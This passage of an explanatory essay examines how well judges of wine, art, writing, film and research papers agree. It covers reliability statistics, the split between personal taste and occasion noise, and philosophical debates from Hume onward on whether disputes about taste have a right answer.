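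This formula gives 0.67 for four-judge wine panels. It also explains why Cronbach's alpha for abstract art was 0.92 in Leder and colleagues' study, even though two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2. Each group had about 47 women, and 47 × 0.2/(1 + 46 × 0.2) is 0.92. Leder and colleagues warn that alpha can greatly overstate agreement for this reason.

The formula also works in reverse. This table shows the average correlation between two judges that would produce a given reliability:

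| Reliability of the panel's average | Panel of 5 | Panel of 10 | Panel of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

A panel of ten poets could therefore reach a reliability of 0.80 while agreeing with each other less than wine judges do. The panel's reliability is the right figure for a researcher who will average all ten ratings. But a company that plans to hire one of those poets to rate AI-written stories needs to know how closely two poets agree, because another poet might give quite different ratings.

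The same issue has come up in research on film awards. Earlier studies used Cronbach's alpha to argue that the organisations that give these awards largely agree on the best films, but Dekker and Popik (2013) dispute this.

Judges' ratings also tend to correlate less when the entries are closer in quality. Suppose that differences in quality that all judges recognise contribute 4 units of variance to their ratings, and that each judge's personal taste and occasion noise together contribute another 4. The correlation between two judges is then 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If an organiser removes the weaker entries and the shared part falls to 1 unit, the correlation drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, even though the judges are just as skilled. Agreement is easier on stories by schoolchildren, which may range from barely readable to very good. Finalists in a major contest, or stories from several of the best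 AI models, are likely to be much closer in quality.

Experts also seem to agree more than novices about writing. When researchers compared the two groups as judges of creative work, the experts agreed much more closely, and the novices agreed so little that it raised doubts about using their ratings.

Experts may manage without a rubric because they share standards that are hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, looked for such standards in 2.8 million texts from seven fields, using real outcomes such as prizes, acceptances and readers' votes. They trained one AI model on the texts and their outcomes, and another only on how the texts scored on written criteria and automatic checks. In humour, creative writing and peer review, written criteria captured 61 to 85 percent of the predictable preferences.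 Criteria that nobody has thought of yet could account for some of the shortfall, although the researchers tried to estimate how much those would add.

One study suggests that people can agree on qualities that are hard to describe. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one language model could convey a concept to another by labelling examples. The models did poorly on concepts such as "comic voice", which depend on awareness of identity and social groups. But people showed moderate to high agreement on 76 percent of the concepts the models did poorly on.

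### Academic peer review

Peer reviewers often disagree about research papers, even though papers might seem easier to assess objectively than poems. Reviewers can check whether an experiment had a control group or whether a proof is correct, but they also have to decide whether a paper is original and important. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues' meta-analysis of 48 studies found a mean kappa of 0.17 between reviewers of the same manuscript. If two reviewers each recommend half of the papers they read, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 59 percent of them, compared with 50 percent by chance.

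Journals and conferences usually rely on more than one reviewer, so agreement between whole committees matters more to authors. NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, has measured this twice. In 2014 its organisers had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The second figure describes the same disagreements but is higher because it leaves out the many papers that both committees rejected.

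The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 38 percent of the papers, and each would have rejected three quarters of the papers the other accepted. Compared with that baseline, the 2014 result corresponds to a kappa of about 0.3. This is higher than Bornmann's average for individual reviewers, as expected when committees combine several opinions, although journals and conferences also differ in other ways.

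NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers, and the organisers again estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference reran the process.

### How the fields compare

Some of these results become easier to compare if the number of judges is the same. The last column of this table is a new calculation, which uses the formula above to estimate the reliability of a ten-judge panel in each field:

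| Judges and works | Same judge, two occasions | Two different judges | Average of ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine judges (Ashton) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Critics rating films (The Creativity Post) | – | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Viewers rating films (The Creativity Post) | – | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Non-experts rating abstract art (Leder and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Non-experts rating faces (Leder and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.90–0.93 |

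All the figures in the last column fall within the range that studies using the consensual assessment technique typically report. So expert judges of poems and stories can produce those studies' impressive results without agreeing more closely than film critics or wine judges do. The table omits peer review because a kappa for accepting or rejecting papers isn't comparable with a correlation between scores.

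The fields differ more in how much better judges agree with themselves than with each other. Wine judges match their own earlier ratings only somewhat better than they match each other's. People rating abstract art repeat their own ratings fairly well but agree little with one another, so much more of their disagreement seems to come from personal taste. Each NeurIPS committee reviewed a paper only once, so the experiments can't show whether opposite decisions came from different ideas of good research or from reviewers who would have judged the same paper differently on another day.

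## Is the disagreement error or a difference in taste?

Two judges who score a story differently may have different tastes, or one of them may have been tired. To find out how much each explanation contributes, researchers treat a rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = shared value + severity + personal taste + occasion noise

The shared value is the average score the work would get from everyone who might have judged it. Personal taste is the judge's stable liking or dislike for this work, after accounting for its shared value and the judge's usual severity. Occasion noise is the part of the score that none of these explains.

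Suppose a poster has a shared value of 6 out of 10. One designer usually marks a point below colleagues, adds two points for the lettering and takes off half a point because of a headache, giving it 6.5. We can't recover those four numbers from the 6.5 alone, but we can work out the poster's shared value from other designers' scores for it, and how harshly this designer usually marks from their scores for other posters. Together these predict a score of 5. The remaining 1.5 points could be taste, noise or both, and we can't tell which until the designer rates the poster again.

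Generalizability theory applies this reasoning to a whole set of ratings. It estimates how much of the variance, a measure of how spread out the ratings are, comes from each source. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use the same breakdown for professional decisions such as prison sentences and insurance premiums, but with different names:

| Part of a rating | Name in generalizability theory | Name in *Noise* |
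|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Effect of the work | The average judgment of the case |
| Severity | Effect of the judge | Level noise |
| Personal taste | Judge-by-work interaction | Stable pattern noise |
| Occasion noise | Residual, or error | Occasion noise |

In *Noise*, "pattern noise" without the word "stable" covers both personal taste and occasion noise, because most studies can't separate them.

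### When is a difference between judges noise?

*Noise* describes a study in which 208 American federal judges each sentenced the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average sentence was 7 years, and sentences for the same defendant had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Some of this variation came from differences in the judges' overall severity, which had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The rest was pattern noise, which arises when, for example, a judge is lenient in general but harsh towards repeat offenders. Variances add but standard deviations don't, so pattern noise had a standard deviation of √(3.4² − 2.4²), or about 2.4 years, and mattered about as much as severity.

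Each judge sentenced each defendant only once, so the study couldn't show whether these patterns would last. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think most of them would. If all the pattern noise were temporary, the same judge's sentences for the same case would differ by about 2.8 years on average from one occasion to the next, which seems implausible. They also cite experiments by Alexander Todorov's group at Princeton, in which people rated the same faces twice, a week apart. Differences between the faces explained only 18 percent of the variance in ratings of trustworthiness. Stable pattern noise made up the largest part of the rest, followed by level noise and then occasion noise. The group found the same order when people rated their preferences among cars or foods.

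The word "noise" suggests that all this variation is a mistake. A reviewer in Prospect objected to the term and asked what the "signal" was supposed to be. Kahneman's answer, as The Conversation reports it, is that noise is "the variability where you don't want it." Two underwriters at one insurance company should quote similar premiums for the same risk because both speak for the company. *Noise* sets matters of taste apart and says nobody expects ten film critics or ten wine tasters to agree.

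Yet the book also uses wine judges as an example of occasion noise, citing Hodgson's finding that the same judge often gives the same wine different scores. These positions are compatible, because a legitimate difference in taste may explain why two tasters disagree, but not why one taster scores the same wine differently an hour later.

Personal taste can still cause problems for whoever relies on the rating. *Noise* describes a film producer who backs an unusual project because he or she likes the script, which is a costly mistake if nobody else likes it. A winery that enters an oaky wine in a contest doesn't choose its judges, so it is unlucky if it gets one with a lasting dislike of oaky wines, even though that dislike is a legitimate taste.

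Some stable differences between judges come from skill or error rather than taste. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein point out that one forecaster's much greater accuracy would look like pattern noise if nobody could check the outcomes. An editor who alone notices that a story's plot makes no sense would also disagree with colleagues consistently, as would a winemaker who has stopped noticing a common fault. A second rating can show that a difference lasts, but not whether it comes from different preferences, sharper perception or a blind spot.

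### Is severity part of taste?

A judge's severity matters most when different judges rate different works. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals that teams produced with and without AI, four raters scored every submission. Their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts such differences as disagreement. But the harshest rater lowered every team's score by the same amount, so severity did not affect the comparison between teams. If each rater had scored only some of the submissions, a team's score could have differed by more than two points depending on who read its work.

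Generalizability theory handles this with two coefficients, both of which appear in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026). The relative coefficient leaves out severity, so it suits a contest that only needs to rank its entries. The absolute coefficient counts severity as error, so it suits a contest that gives gold to every wine scoring 90 or more. In that contest, a harsh judge can keep a wine from winning gold even if all the judges rank the wines identically.

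Researchers disagree about whether a harsh judge is expressing a taste. Someone who gives every abstract painting a low score may dislike abstract art, or may just avoid the top of the scale. Leder and colleagues therefore calculated in two ways how much of taste is personal. Among the women who rated according to their own preferences, the personal share was 74 percent for abstract art and 36 percent for faces when they ignored severity. When they counted severity as taste, the figures rose to 79 and 44 percent. *Warm, lively, rough?* uses the same two calculations and suggests that the right answer lies in between.

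Some statistical models can treat personal taste as inconsistency. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes a model that gives each rater a general severity and an additional severity towards each person being rated. If a rater's additional severity varies a lot, the model classes the rater as inconsistent. That may be reasonable for an exam, where examiners should apply the same standard to everyone. In a study of fiction, the model could also class a critic as inconsistent for loving satire and hating romance, even if the critic would give identical scores next year.

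### Estimating taste and noise from two correlations

A full analysis needs the individual ratings, but two published correlations are enough for a rough estimate. Let *S*, *T* and *N* be the variances due to shared value, personal taste and occasion noise. Severity needs no term because it doesn't affect correlations.

Two judges' ratings of the same works have only the shared value in common, so their expected correlation is:

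agreement = *S*/(*S* + *T* + *N*)

One judge's repeated ratings have both the shared value and the judge's personal taste in common:

self-consistency = (*S* + *T*)/(*S* + *T* + *N*)

Agreement therefore estimates the shared portion of the variance, and self-consistency estimates the shared and personal portions together. Subtracting agreement from self-consistency gives the portion due to personal taste, and subtracting self-consistency from 1 gives the portion due to occasion noise. This is why self-consistency can serve as an upper limit on how much agreement to expect, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains.

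Leder and colleagues published both the correlations and the variances, so the method can be checked against their data. For the women who rated abstract art by their own taste, the variances were 0.460 for shared taste, 1.342 for personal taste and 0.653 for error. From these, the formulas predict an agreement of 0.19 and a self-consistency of 0.73. The reported agreement was 0.19 to 0.21 and the reported self-consistency was 0.71, though these figures also cover the women who guessed other people's preferences.

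In Ashton's review, wine judges' agreement with each other averaged 0.34 and their self-consistency averaged 0.50. These figures imply that 34 percent of the variance is shared taste, 16 percent is personal taste and 50 percent is occasion noise. But the averages combine several studies, so the two figures may not describe the same judges or wines. A wine study that measured both found an agreement of 0.41 and a self-consistency of 0.73, which would put personal taste at 32 percent.

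The last column below shows how much of the disagreement between two judges comes from taste. Both judges are rating the same work, so its shared value cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. That leaves taste and noise, and taste's share is *T*/(*T* + *N*). All the percentages are new calculations that leave out severity:

| Judges and works | Shared taste | Personal taste | Occasion noise | Share of disagreement due to taste |
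|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine judges (Ashton's averages) | 34% | 16% | 50% | 24% |
| Wine judges (study that measured both) | 41% | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Non-experts rating abstract art (Leder and colleagues) | 19% | 55% | 27% | 67% |
| Non-experts rating faces (Leder and colleagues) | 50% | 29% | 21% | 59% |

Noise accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement between wine judges according to Ashton's averages, but taste accounts for slightly more than half according to the other study's figures. The evidence on wine is therefore too limited to show which matters more, although both calculations show a substantial amount of each. For abstract art, most of the disagreement is taste.

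Asking judges to put their own taste aside may not bring them closer together. In Leder and colleagues' study, women who guessed what others would like showed less personal taste in abstract art than those who gave their own opinion (a variance of 0.967 instead of 1.342), but the shared variance hardly differed and the error was higher. The instruction seems to have replaced some taste with guesswork. For faces, where people have a better idea of what others like, the shared variance was higher among those who guessed. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

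People also differ widely in their taste in voices. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) asked 62 people to rate 22 trained singers. Each singer performed the same material as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and spoke the words in two ways. Preferences were highly personal in all five styles. Listeners agreed more about opera than about pop, although the researchers had expected them to agree least about opera because it is the most specialised kind of singing.

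### What the estimates assume

These calculations assume that occasion noise is independent from one rating to the next, but it often isn't, especially if the two ratings are close together in time. A judge in a bad mood all morning may mark a wine down at ten o'clock and again at eleven. The scores match, so the calculation counts the effect of the mood as personal taste. Judges may also remember their first answer and repeat it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think it is generally impossible to get a truly independent second judgment, particularly for complex cases.

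Quick retests therefore make judges look more self-consistent than they are and exaggerate the role of personal taste. Suppose wine judges' self-consistency would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 if they tasted the wines again a month later. Personal taste would then account for 6 percent of the variance instead of 16 percent, and occasion noise would rise to 60 percent. A very long gap can make judges look less self-consistent and understate personal taste, because their tastes may have changed.

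Noise can also affect a whole panel in the same way. If its members all taste the wines in the same order, the calculation will count any resulting error as shared taste.

If the repeated wines vary more in quality than the wines used to compare judges, that alone will make self-consistency look higher, and the gap between the two correlations will no longer measure taste. In the safest design, the same judges rate the same works on both occasions.

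An average self-consistency score can hide large differences between judges. A panel with two very steady judges and two erratic ones could have the same average as a panel of four moderately steady ones. Whether the erratic judges' scores should count for less is a separate question. Cao and Stokes (2010, *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*) separated each judge's bias, ability to tell wines apart and random variation at an American contest to find out why particular judges disagreed with the rest.

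### How well can anyone predict a judge's rating?

The limit on how well IMDb's scores can predict one viewer's ratings also applies to wine. Even a perfect measure of shared taste would correlate with one judge's ratings only at the square root of the average correlation between judges. Ashton's average is 0.34, so the limit is √0.34, or about 0.58.

A perfect model of one particular judge would account for that judge's personal taste as well as shared taste. Its predictions would correlate with the judge's next set of ratings at the square root of the judge's self-consistency, which is √0.50, or 0.71. It couldn't do any better, because the remaining variation comes from things like a headache, which can't be predicted from the item being rated. A correlation of 0.58 with a single judge might therefore look mediocre even though it is the best possible result for a measure of shared taste.

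Averaging several judges raises the limit. The shared value stays the same in the average, while the variance from taste and noise shrinks in proportion to the number of judges. In terms of these variances, the formula for the reliability of a panel of *k* judges, which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula, is:

*R* = *S*/(*S* + (*T* + *N*)/*k*)

The average score of four wine judges has a reliability of about 0.67, so a perfect measure of their shared taste would correlate with it at √0.67, or about 0.82.

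Results for the four Australian wine critics match the formula. *The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics* reports an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement that treats the critics as interchangeable) of 0.426. For four judges, the formula converts this to a reliability of 0.748, the same value the paper reports for the critics' average.

Adding judges to a panel reduces the effects of both personal taste and occasion noise, so the formula treats them alike. Having the same judge rate a work again reduces only the noise. If one wine judge tasted each wine an unlimited number of times, with independent occasion noise each time, the average rating would still include that judge's personal taste. Its correlation with shared taste would be √(0.34/0.50), or 0.82, about the same as for four judges who each taste the wine once. An organiser who wants to know what judges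 in general think would therefore learn more from adding judges than from repeat tastings by the same one.

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that several language models had produced for 290 sentences. Differences in how harshly the annotators rated accounted for 29 percent of the variance from random factors, and individual annotators' reactions to particular sentences accounted for another 23 percent. In a separate calculation, the choice of model accounted for only 0.7 percent of the total variation. Removing one annotator could change which model won, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last depending on which one was removed.

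The researchers used generalizability theory to calculate that they would need 27 annotators to reach a reliability of 0.8 with the same 290 sentences. With only three annotators, even 500,000 sentences wouldn't be enough, because extra sentences don't cancel out those three people's preferences.

### Groups of readers with different standards

The calculations so far treat each judge's taste as unique, but some judges may share a taste that others don't. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) looked for groups with shared tastes among 53 readers who graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers included English teachers, scientists, writers, editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to find out what standards the readers used.

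On a nine-point scale, every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 percent of papers received at least seven. With 53 readers, a few unusual opinions are enough to fill most of the scale, so these figures make the disagreement look greater than it was. The median correlation between readers was 0.31, slightly below Ashton's average for wine judges.

The researchers then used factor analysis to find readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit, along with five "schools of thought" that valued different qualities. One school cared most about ideas, while another put more weight on grammar and punctuation. Profession didn't explain much of the disagreement. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

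Occasion noise is an unlikely cause of these schools, because one reader's bad mood doesn't affect another reader's grades. Factor analysis can therefore reveal some lasting differences even when everyone grades each paper only once. The schools also complicate the use of the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes that panels come from the same pool of judges. Two panels of readers who care most about ideas will agree more than the formula predicts from the overall correlation. If one panel cares most about ideas and the other about grammar, they will agree less than it predicts, and adding more readers of the same kind to each panel won't fix this.

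But more than half of the variation in grades didn't fit either the general agreement or the schools. Diederich and colleagues attributed it to random variation or to the preferences of individual readers, without separating the two. Many AI studies have the same problem. In the study of depression ratings, each combination of patient, model and prompt had only one rating, so differences specific to a combination couldn't be separated from error. The same is true of *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which compared human and AI essay raters.

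Statistical models of individual judges can capture some of their differences in taste. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study in which researchers modeled 173 bail judges from their past decisions, then applied every model to the same 141,833 cases. Stable patterns accounted for 26 percent of the variance in the models' decisions, and differences in severity accounted for 7 percent. The models left out occasion noise, so all of these differences were stable.

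This method only finds tastes that follow a rule the model can learn, such as a preference for short sentences. If a reader loves one story because the narrator sounds like an old friend, the method will miss it. Only repeated ratings by the same judges can separate that kind of taste from noise. These ratings are harder to collect for stories and images than for wine, because a judge can't recognise an unmarked glass but may well remember a story. Researchers therefore need to leave a long enough gap between the two ratings, or include enough other stories, for the second rating to be a new judgment.

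## Is there a right answer when qualified judges differ?

Two editors may disagree about a story's score every time they reread it. Their disagreement isn't occasion noise, but one of them could still be wrong. Calling either editor wrong requires a ground truth, meaning an answer that counts as correct. Philosophers have long argued about whether matters of taste have one, and much of that argument goes back to an essay by David Hume.

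### Hume's true judges

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two opinions that pass for common sense. One is that a feeling about a work can't be mistaken, because it doesn't describe anything outside the person who has it. The other is that some comparisons are absurd. Hume thought that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as wrong as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He observed that people accept the equality of tastes when two works are close in merit but forget it when the works are far apart.

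Hume's solution is to define the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of true judges. These judges notice small details, an ability Hume calls delicacy, and have practised judging the art in question. They have also compared many works, are free from prejudice, and have the good sense to see how a work's parts fit together and serve its purpose. Few people have all five qualities.

To explain delicacy, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Each man was right about the flavour he noticed but missed the one the other noticed. Hume adds that they would have been just as good at tasting if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would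 have been harder to prove. Critics of poetry have no such physical proof, so they can only show that a principle their opponent already accepts in other poems applies to the one in dispute.

Hume would have counted occasion noise as error. He thought people need a calm mind and a suitable time and place to judge well, and that they should read an important work more than once because the first reading is hurried and confused. Studies that collect one quick rating per story from each expert don't meet his standard.

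But Hume also thought that some differences between good judges are nobody's fault, and that in these cases "we seek in vain for a standard". He traced them to temperament and to the customs of a judge's own time and country. A reader's temperament can change with age, so that he loves Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Temperament also differs between readers. Some can't forgive a blemish, while others pardon twenty absurdities for one inspired line. The schools of thought that Diederich and colleagues found among readers may be a modern example. Customs make some works feel more familiar to a judge than others.

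Both excuses have limits. A critic can prefer comedy without blame, but a critic who condemns everything else is making an error. Hume also refused to excuse a poem that presents cruelty without disapproval, whatever the customs of the poet's time.

Hume admitted that it is hard to tell true judges from pretenders. It would be circular to identify good judges by the works they like and good works by the judges who like them. Whether a work has lasted provides a separate test of its quality. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite changes in government, religion and language. Someone's response to works like these is therefore evidence of how well they judge. An organiser could test judges on old works and then trust them on new ones, although the ability to judge Homer may be of little help in judging advertising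 images.

### Why should anyone care what true judges like?

Even if we could find true judges and they all preferred string quartets, someone who enjoys pop ballads and finds quartets boring doesn't seem to make a mistake by sticking with the ballads. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this "the real problem" in the title of a 2002 article on Hume.

According to Riggle's summary in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (2013), Levinson holds that a work's value consists in its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, who are those able to fully appreciate the masterpieces that have lasted. On this view, anyone who wants the most rewarding experiences has a reason to develop the same sensibility.

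Levinson saw that if all ideal critics prefer the same works, people who improve their taste will become more alike and lose part of what makes them individuals. He replied that ideal critics could still have different favourites among works of equal value. Riggle isn't convinced, because a passing wish to see one painter's work today rather than another's may have nothing to do with a person's character.

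Levinson's answer gives a reason to people who want to develop their taste, but much less of one to a company choosing pictures for birthday cards, because its customers want a card they like now.

### Can both judges be right?

Many people would say that two judges with different tastes can both be right. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks he isn't. Both know the paintings well and have thought carefully about the question. Some disputes about taste do involve a mistake. If someone judges one actress prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the second looked like, a photograph may change his mind.

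A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible:

1. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
2. If Matisse isn't better, Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. Therefore one of them has made a mistake.

One response is that Olivia and Felicity don't actually disagree. On this view, Olivia means only that she prefers Matisse and Felicity means only that she doesn't, so both can be telling the truth. Kölbel objects that believing Matisse is better is different from believing that one prefers him. If Olivia looks at more paintings and changes her mind, she can say that she was wrong to think Matisse better, but she wasn't wrong that she preferred him at the time.

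Kölbel's own solution is relativism, on which Olivia and Felicity disagree about a single claim that is true from Olivia's perspective and false from Felicity's. People make a mistake only when they believe something that isn't true from their own perspective, so the third step of the argument no longer applies as it stands.

John MacFarlane's version of relativism makes the truth of a claim depend on the taste of whoever is assessing it, who may not be the person who made it. If a designer praised a poster last year but now dislikes it, last year's verdict counts as false by the designer's present taste. The designer should take it back, even though it was reasonable to say at the time.

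Realists accept the argument and conclude that one of the judges has missed something, like the drinkers who couldn't taste the key. This is convincing when a judge can point out what the others missed and they then notice it, as when an editor explains why a plot makes no sense. It is less convincing when nobody seems to have overlooked anything. For example, the reviewers who called the same advertising image "editorial and stylish" and "super heavy" may have seen the same features and liked them to different degrees.

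Kölbel has two further objections to realism. First, we treat a dispute about the number of chairs in a room as a sign that somebody has miscounted, but we don't treat a dispute about whether sardines are tasty as a sign of error, and realism alone doesn't explain the difference. Second, it is hard to see how someone who knows all the relevant facts and reasons perfectly could still arrive at a false belief, which makes it difficult for a realist to say that both judges used the right methods and one was unlucky. Schafer (2011) nevertheless argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that realism is compatible with the kind of faultlessness found in disputes about taste.

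In *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Baker (2014) describes Schafer's main idea this way: both people can be justified in their beliefs even though one belief is false. Baker replies that this is also true when two people disagree about the price of milk because one of them saw yesterday's price. Schafer's idea therefore doesn't identify anything special about taste.

Relativism has the opposite problem of permitting too much. If Eve sincerely prefers *Three Blind Mice* to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the claim that the nursery rhyme is better is true from her perspective, and a relativist has to treat her dispute with a Beethoven lover like a dispute about Beethoven and Mozart. A relativist could reply that we should go by how Eve would judge if she refined her taste. But if refining it only means listening for longer, she may still prefer the nursery rhyme. If it means moving towards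 better preferences, the relativist has admitted that some preferences are better than others for everyone.

Baker instead develops Hume's idea of a joint verdict. A claim about a work is true if all the ideal critics who have an opinion on it accept it, and false if they all reject it. If they are divided, it is neither true nor false. On this view, Beethoven's Fifth is better than *Three Blind Mice*, but there may be no fact about whether Beethoven was better than Mozart. Baker presents this as a workable theory and doesn't try to prove it. The theory fits the way people treat disputes about taste better than the alternatives do, because it allows some verdicts to be wrong without requiring every dispute to have a right answer.

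A requirement of unanimity would be difficult to apply strictly to real people, who sometimes make mistakes. Suppose one poem is clearly better than another and each of ten judges independently picks it 95 percent of the time. All ten will pick it only about 60 percent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. Anyone who uses a real panel to find out which questions have answers must therefore accept less than unanimity, and the theory sets no threshold for how much less.

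### What do people think?

Philosophers since Hume have generally assumed that ordinary people treat judgments of beauty as correct or incorrect. Cova, Olivola and colleagues tested this with 2,392 people in 19 countries (*De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, 2019). Participants described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7 percent said that one was correct and the other wasn't. Another 41 percent said both were correct, and 52 percent said neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness in such a case.

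The first answer was the least popular in every region, although its share ranged from 4.8 percent in Europe to 22 percent in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia, 54 percent said both people were correct, while in South America 69 percent said neither was.

The wording may have influenced people, since "I find this beautiful" describes a reaction, and two people can truthfully report different ones. Cova and colleagues checked this by asking Americans about similar disputes over a painting's beauty and the shape of a distant tower. Seventy percent said that one person was correct about the tower, compared with 13 percent for the painting. When the speaker said "This painting is beautiful" instead, the figure for the painting rose to 23 percent, but most people still didn't think that one side had to be wrong.

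*The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* (Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, 2024) replies that philosophers were mainly interested in how people behave. People say there is no disputing about taste, but they argue about films, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as ridiculous. *De gustibus est disputandum* (Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz, 2022) found that most Americans in a representative sample distinguish good taste from bad and think people can improve their taste.

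This behaviour doesn't prove that people secretly believe in right answers. Cova and colleagues suggest that someone arguing about a painting may be trying to change the other person's attitude, and that we may call a taste good because it reveals a trait we admire. The survey's participants also answered questions about things they had chosen for their beauty, which probably didn't include anything like *Three Blind Mice*. People might give different answers about two works of very unequal merit, or about a logo that has to be readable on a phone. Even a unanimous survey would show only what people believe about right answers, and they could be mistaken.

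### Five possible ground truths

Anyone who evaluates creative work has to count something as the right answer, even if philosophers never settle the question. There are at least five options, and each makes a different kind of error possible:

| Ground truth | What would show a judgment wrong |
|---|---|
| A quality in the work | The work lacks the quality, or has one that the judge missed |
| The verdict of a panel | The panel, ideal or actual, reaches a different verdict |
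| The judgment distribution of a named group | The group's ratings are spread differently from what the judgment implies |
| Each judge's own verdict | The same judge rejects it after another careful look |
| A later outcome | The work fares differently from what the judge predicted |

When people can check for a quality in the work, that quality is the best basis for a right answer. If a brief asks for a red car and the car in the image is blue, a judge who says the image follows the brief is wrong, however many other judges agree. It is harder to say who is right when judges see the same qualities but value them differently. Hume thought that some qualities in an object naturally produce a feeling of beauty in people, but that beauty itself is not in the object. Checkable qualities also leave a lot out, as Spangher, Huang and colleagues found when they tested written criteria for creative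 writing.

An ideal panel of Hume's true judges can't be wrong, but nobody can assemble one. A real panel may make mistakes that all its members share, as the Queen Elisabeth jury apparently did when it marked the early pianists too severely. Another panel might also have decided differently, as the paired NeurIPS committees did on many papers. When a panel is divided, its average can be a verdict that no member holds. If five designers give a poster 1 and five give it 5, the average is 3, although none of them thought it was mediocre.

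The judgment distribution, which is the share of a named group of judges who give each possible rating, avoids this problem. For this poster it would be half 1s and half 5s, so a critic who claims that most designers like the poster is wrong. But the distribution can't show that a designer who gives it a 1 is wrong, because that rating is part of the ground truth. The ground truth also includes the ratings of any designers who misread the brief, and any occasion noise in the other ratings.

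Researchers also have to decide which group's judgments they want to estimate, because film critics and filmgoers would give different distributions for the same film. Then they need enough judges from that group to estimate its distribution. If three out of ten designers reject an image, the share of all such designers who would reject it could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent.

Judging outputs by each person's own verdict suits a service that recommends films or edits photographs for an individual. People can still be mistaken, because they may misremember a film or overlook half of a picture. Their verdicts don't show whether the work would be good for anyone else, and a single rating is an imperfect record of what one person thinks because ratings vary from one occasion to the next (occasion noise). Tastes also change with experience. If a student hates a novel and loves it ten years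 later, we have to choose which verdict counts, and choosing the later one because it is better informed brings back something like Hume's true judge.

A later outcome has the advantage that judges can't control it when they give their ratings. Hume relied on lasting admiration to correct the effects of fashion and envy. In a 2003 article on awards, Ginsburgh applied a similar test to film and book prizes and concluded that the prizes are poor predictors of which works last, which means that many juries were wrong if lasting reputation is the ground truth.

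But the verdict sometimes affects the outcome. Ginsburgh and van Ours found signs of this in the piano competition, where a higher rank seems to have helped pianists' later reputations regardless of how well they played. A publisher may also keep a novel in print because it won a prize. Juries can therefore look more accurate than they are, because they helped create the reputations they seem to have predicted.

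Later readers also have tastes of their own. Hume noted that French and English audiences didn't enjoy a comedy by the Roman playwright Terence because its heroine stays offstage, in keeping with ancient customs. Their dislike reflects the audiences as much as the play. And most commercial work never gains a lasting reputation to judge it by. An advertiser can count sales within weeks, but sales also depend on the product's price and on how many people saw the advertisement.

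The purpose of a rating should determine which of these counts as ground truth, and one project may need several. A company could check whether an image follows the brief by looking for the required objects, then use the distribution of its target customers' judgments to find out how much they like it. A single "quality" score would combine these two questions, though only the first clearly has a right answer.

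### Does agreement show that judges are accurate?

Researchers often treat agreement among experts as a sign that they are right. Alison Ashton found in 1985 that agreement and accuracy were correlated in sales and audit forecasts. She could check this because such forecasts have right answers.

There is a good reason to expect this link. Suppose the forecasts of two equally accurate judges each correlate with the true outcome at *v*, and their errors correlate with each other at *e*. The correlation between the two judges is then:

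agreement = *v*² + (1 − *v*²)*e*

If their errors are unrelated, *e* is 0 and agreement depends only on accuracy. Two judges with an accuracy of 0.8 will then agree at 0.64. Two judges with an accuracy of 0.3 will also agree at about 0.64 if their errors correlate at 0.6, so agreement alone can't distinguish the accurate pair from the inaccurate one.

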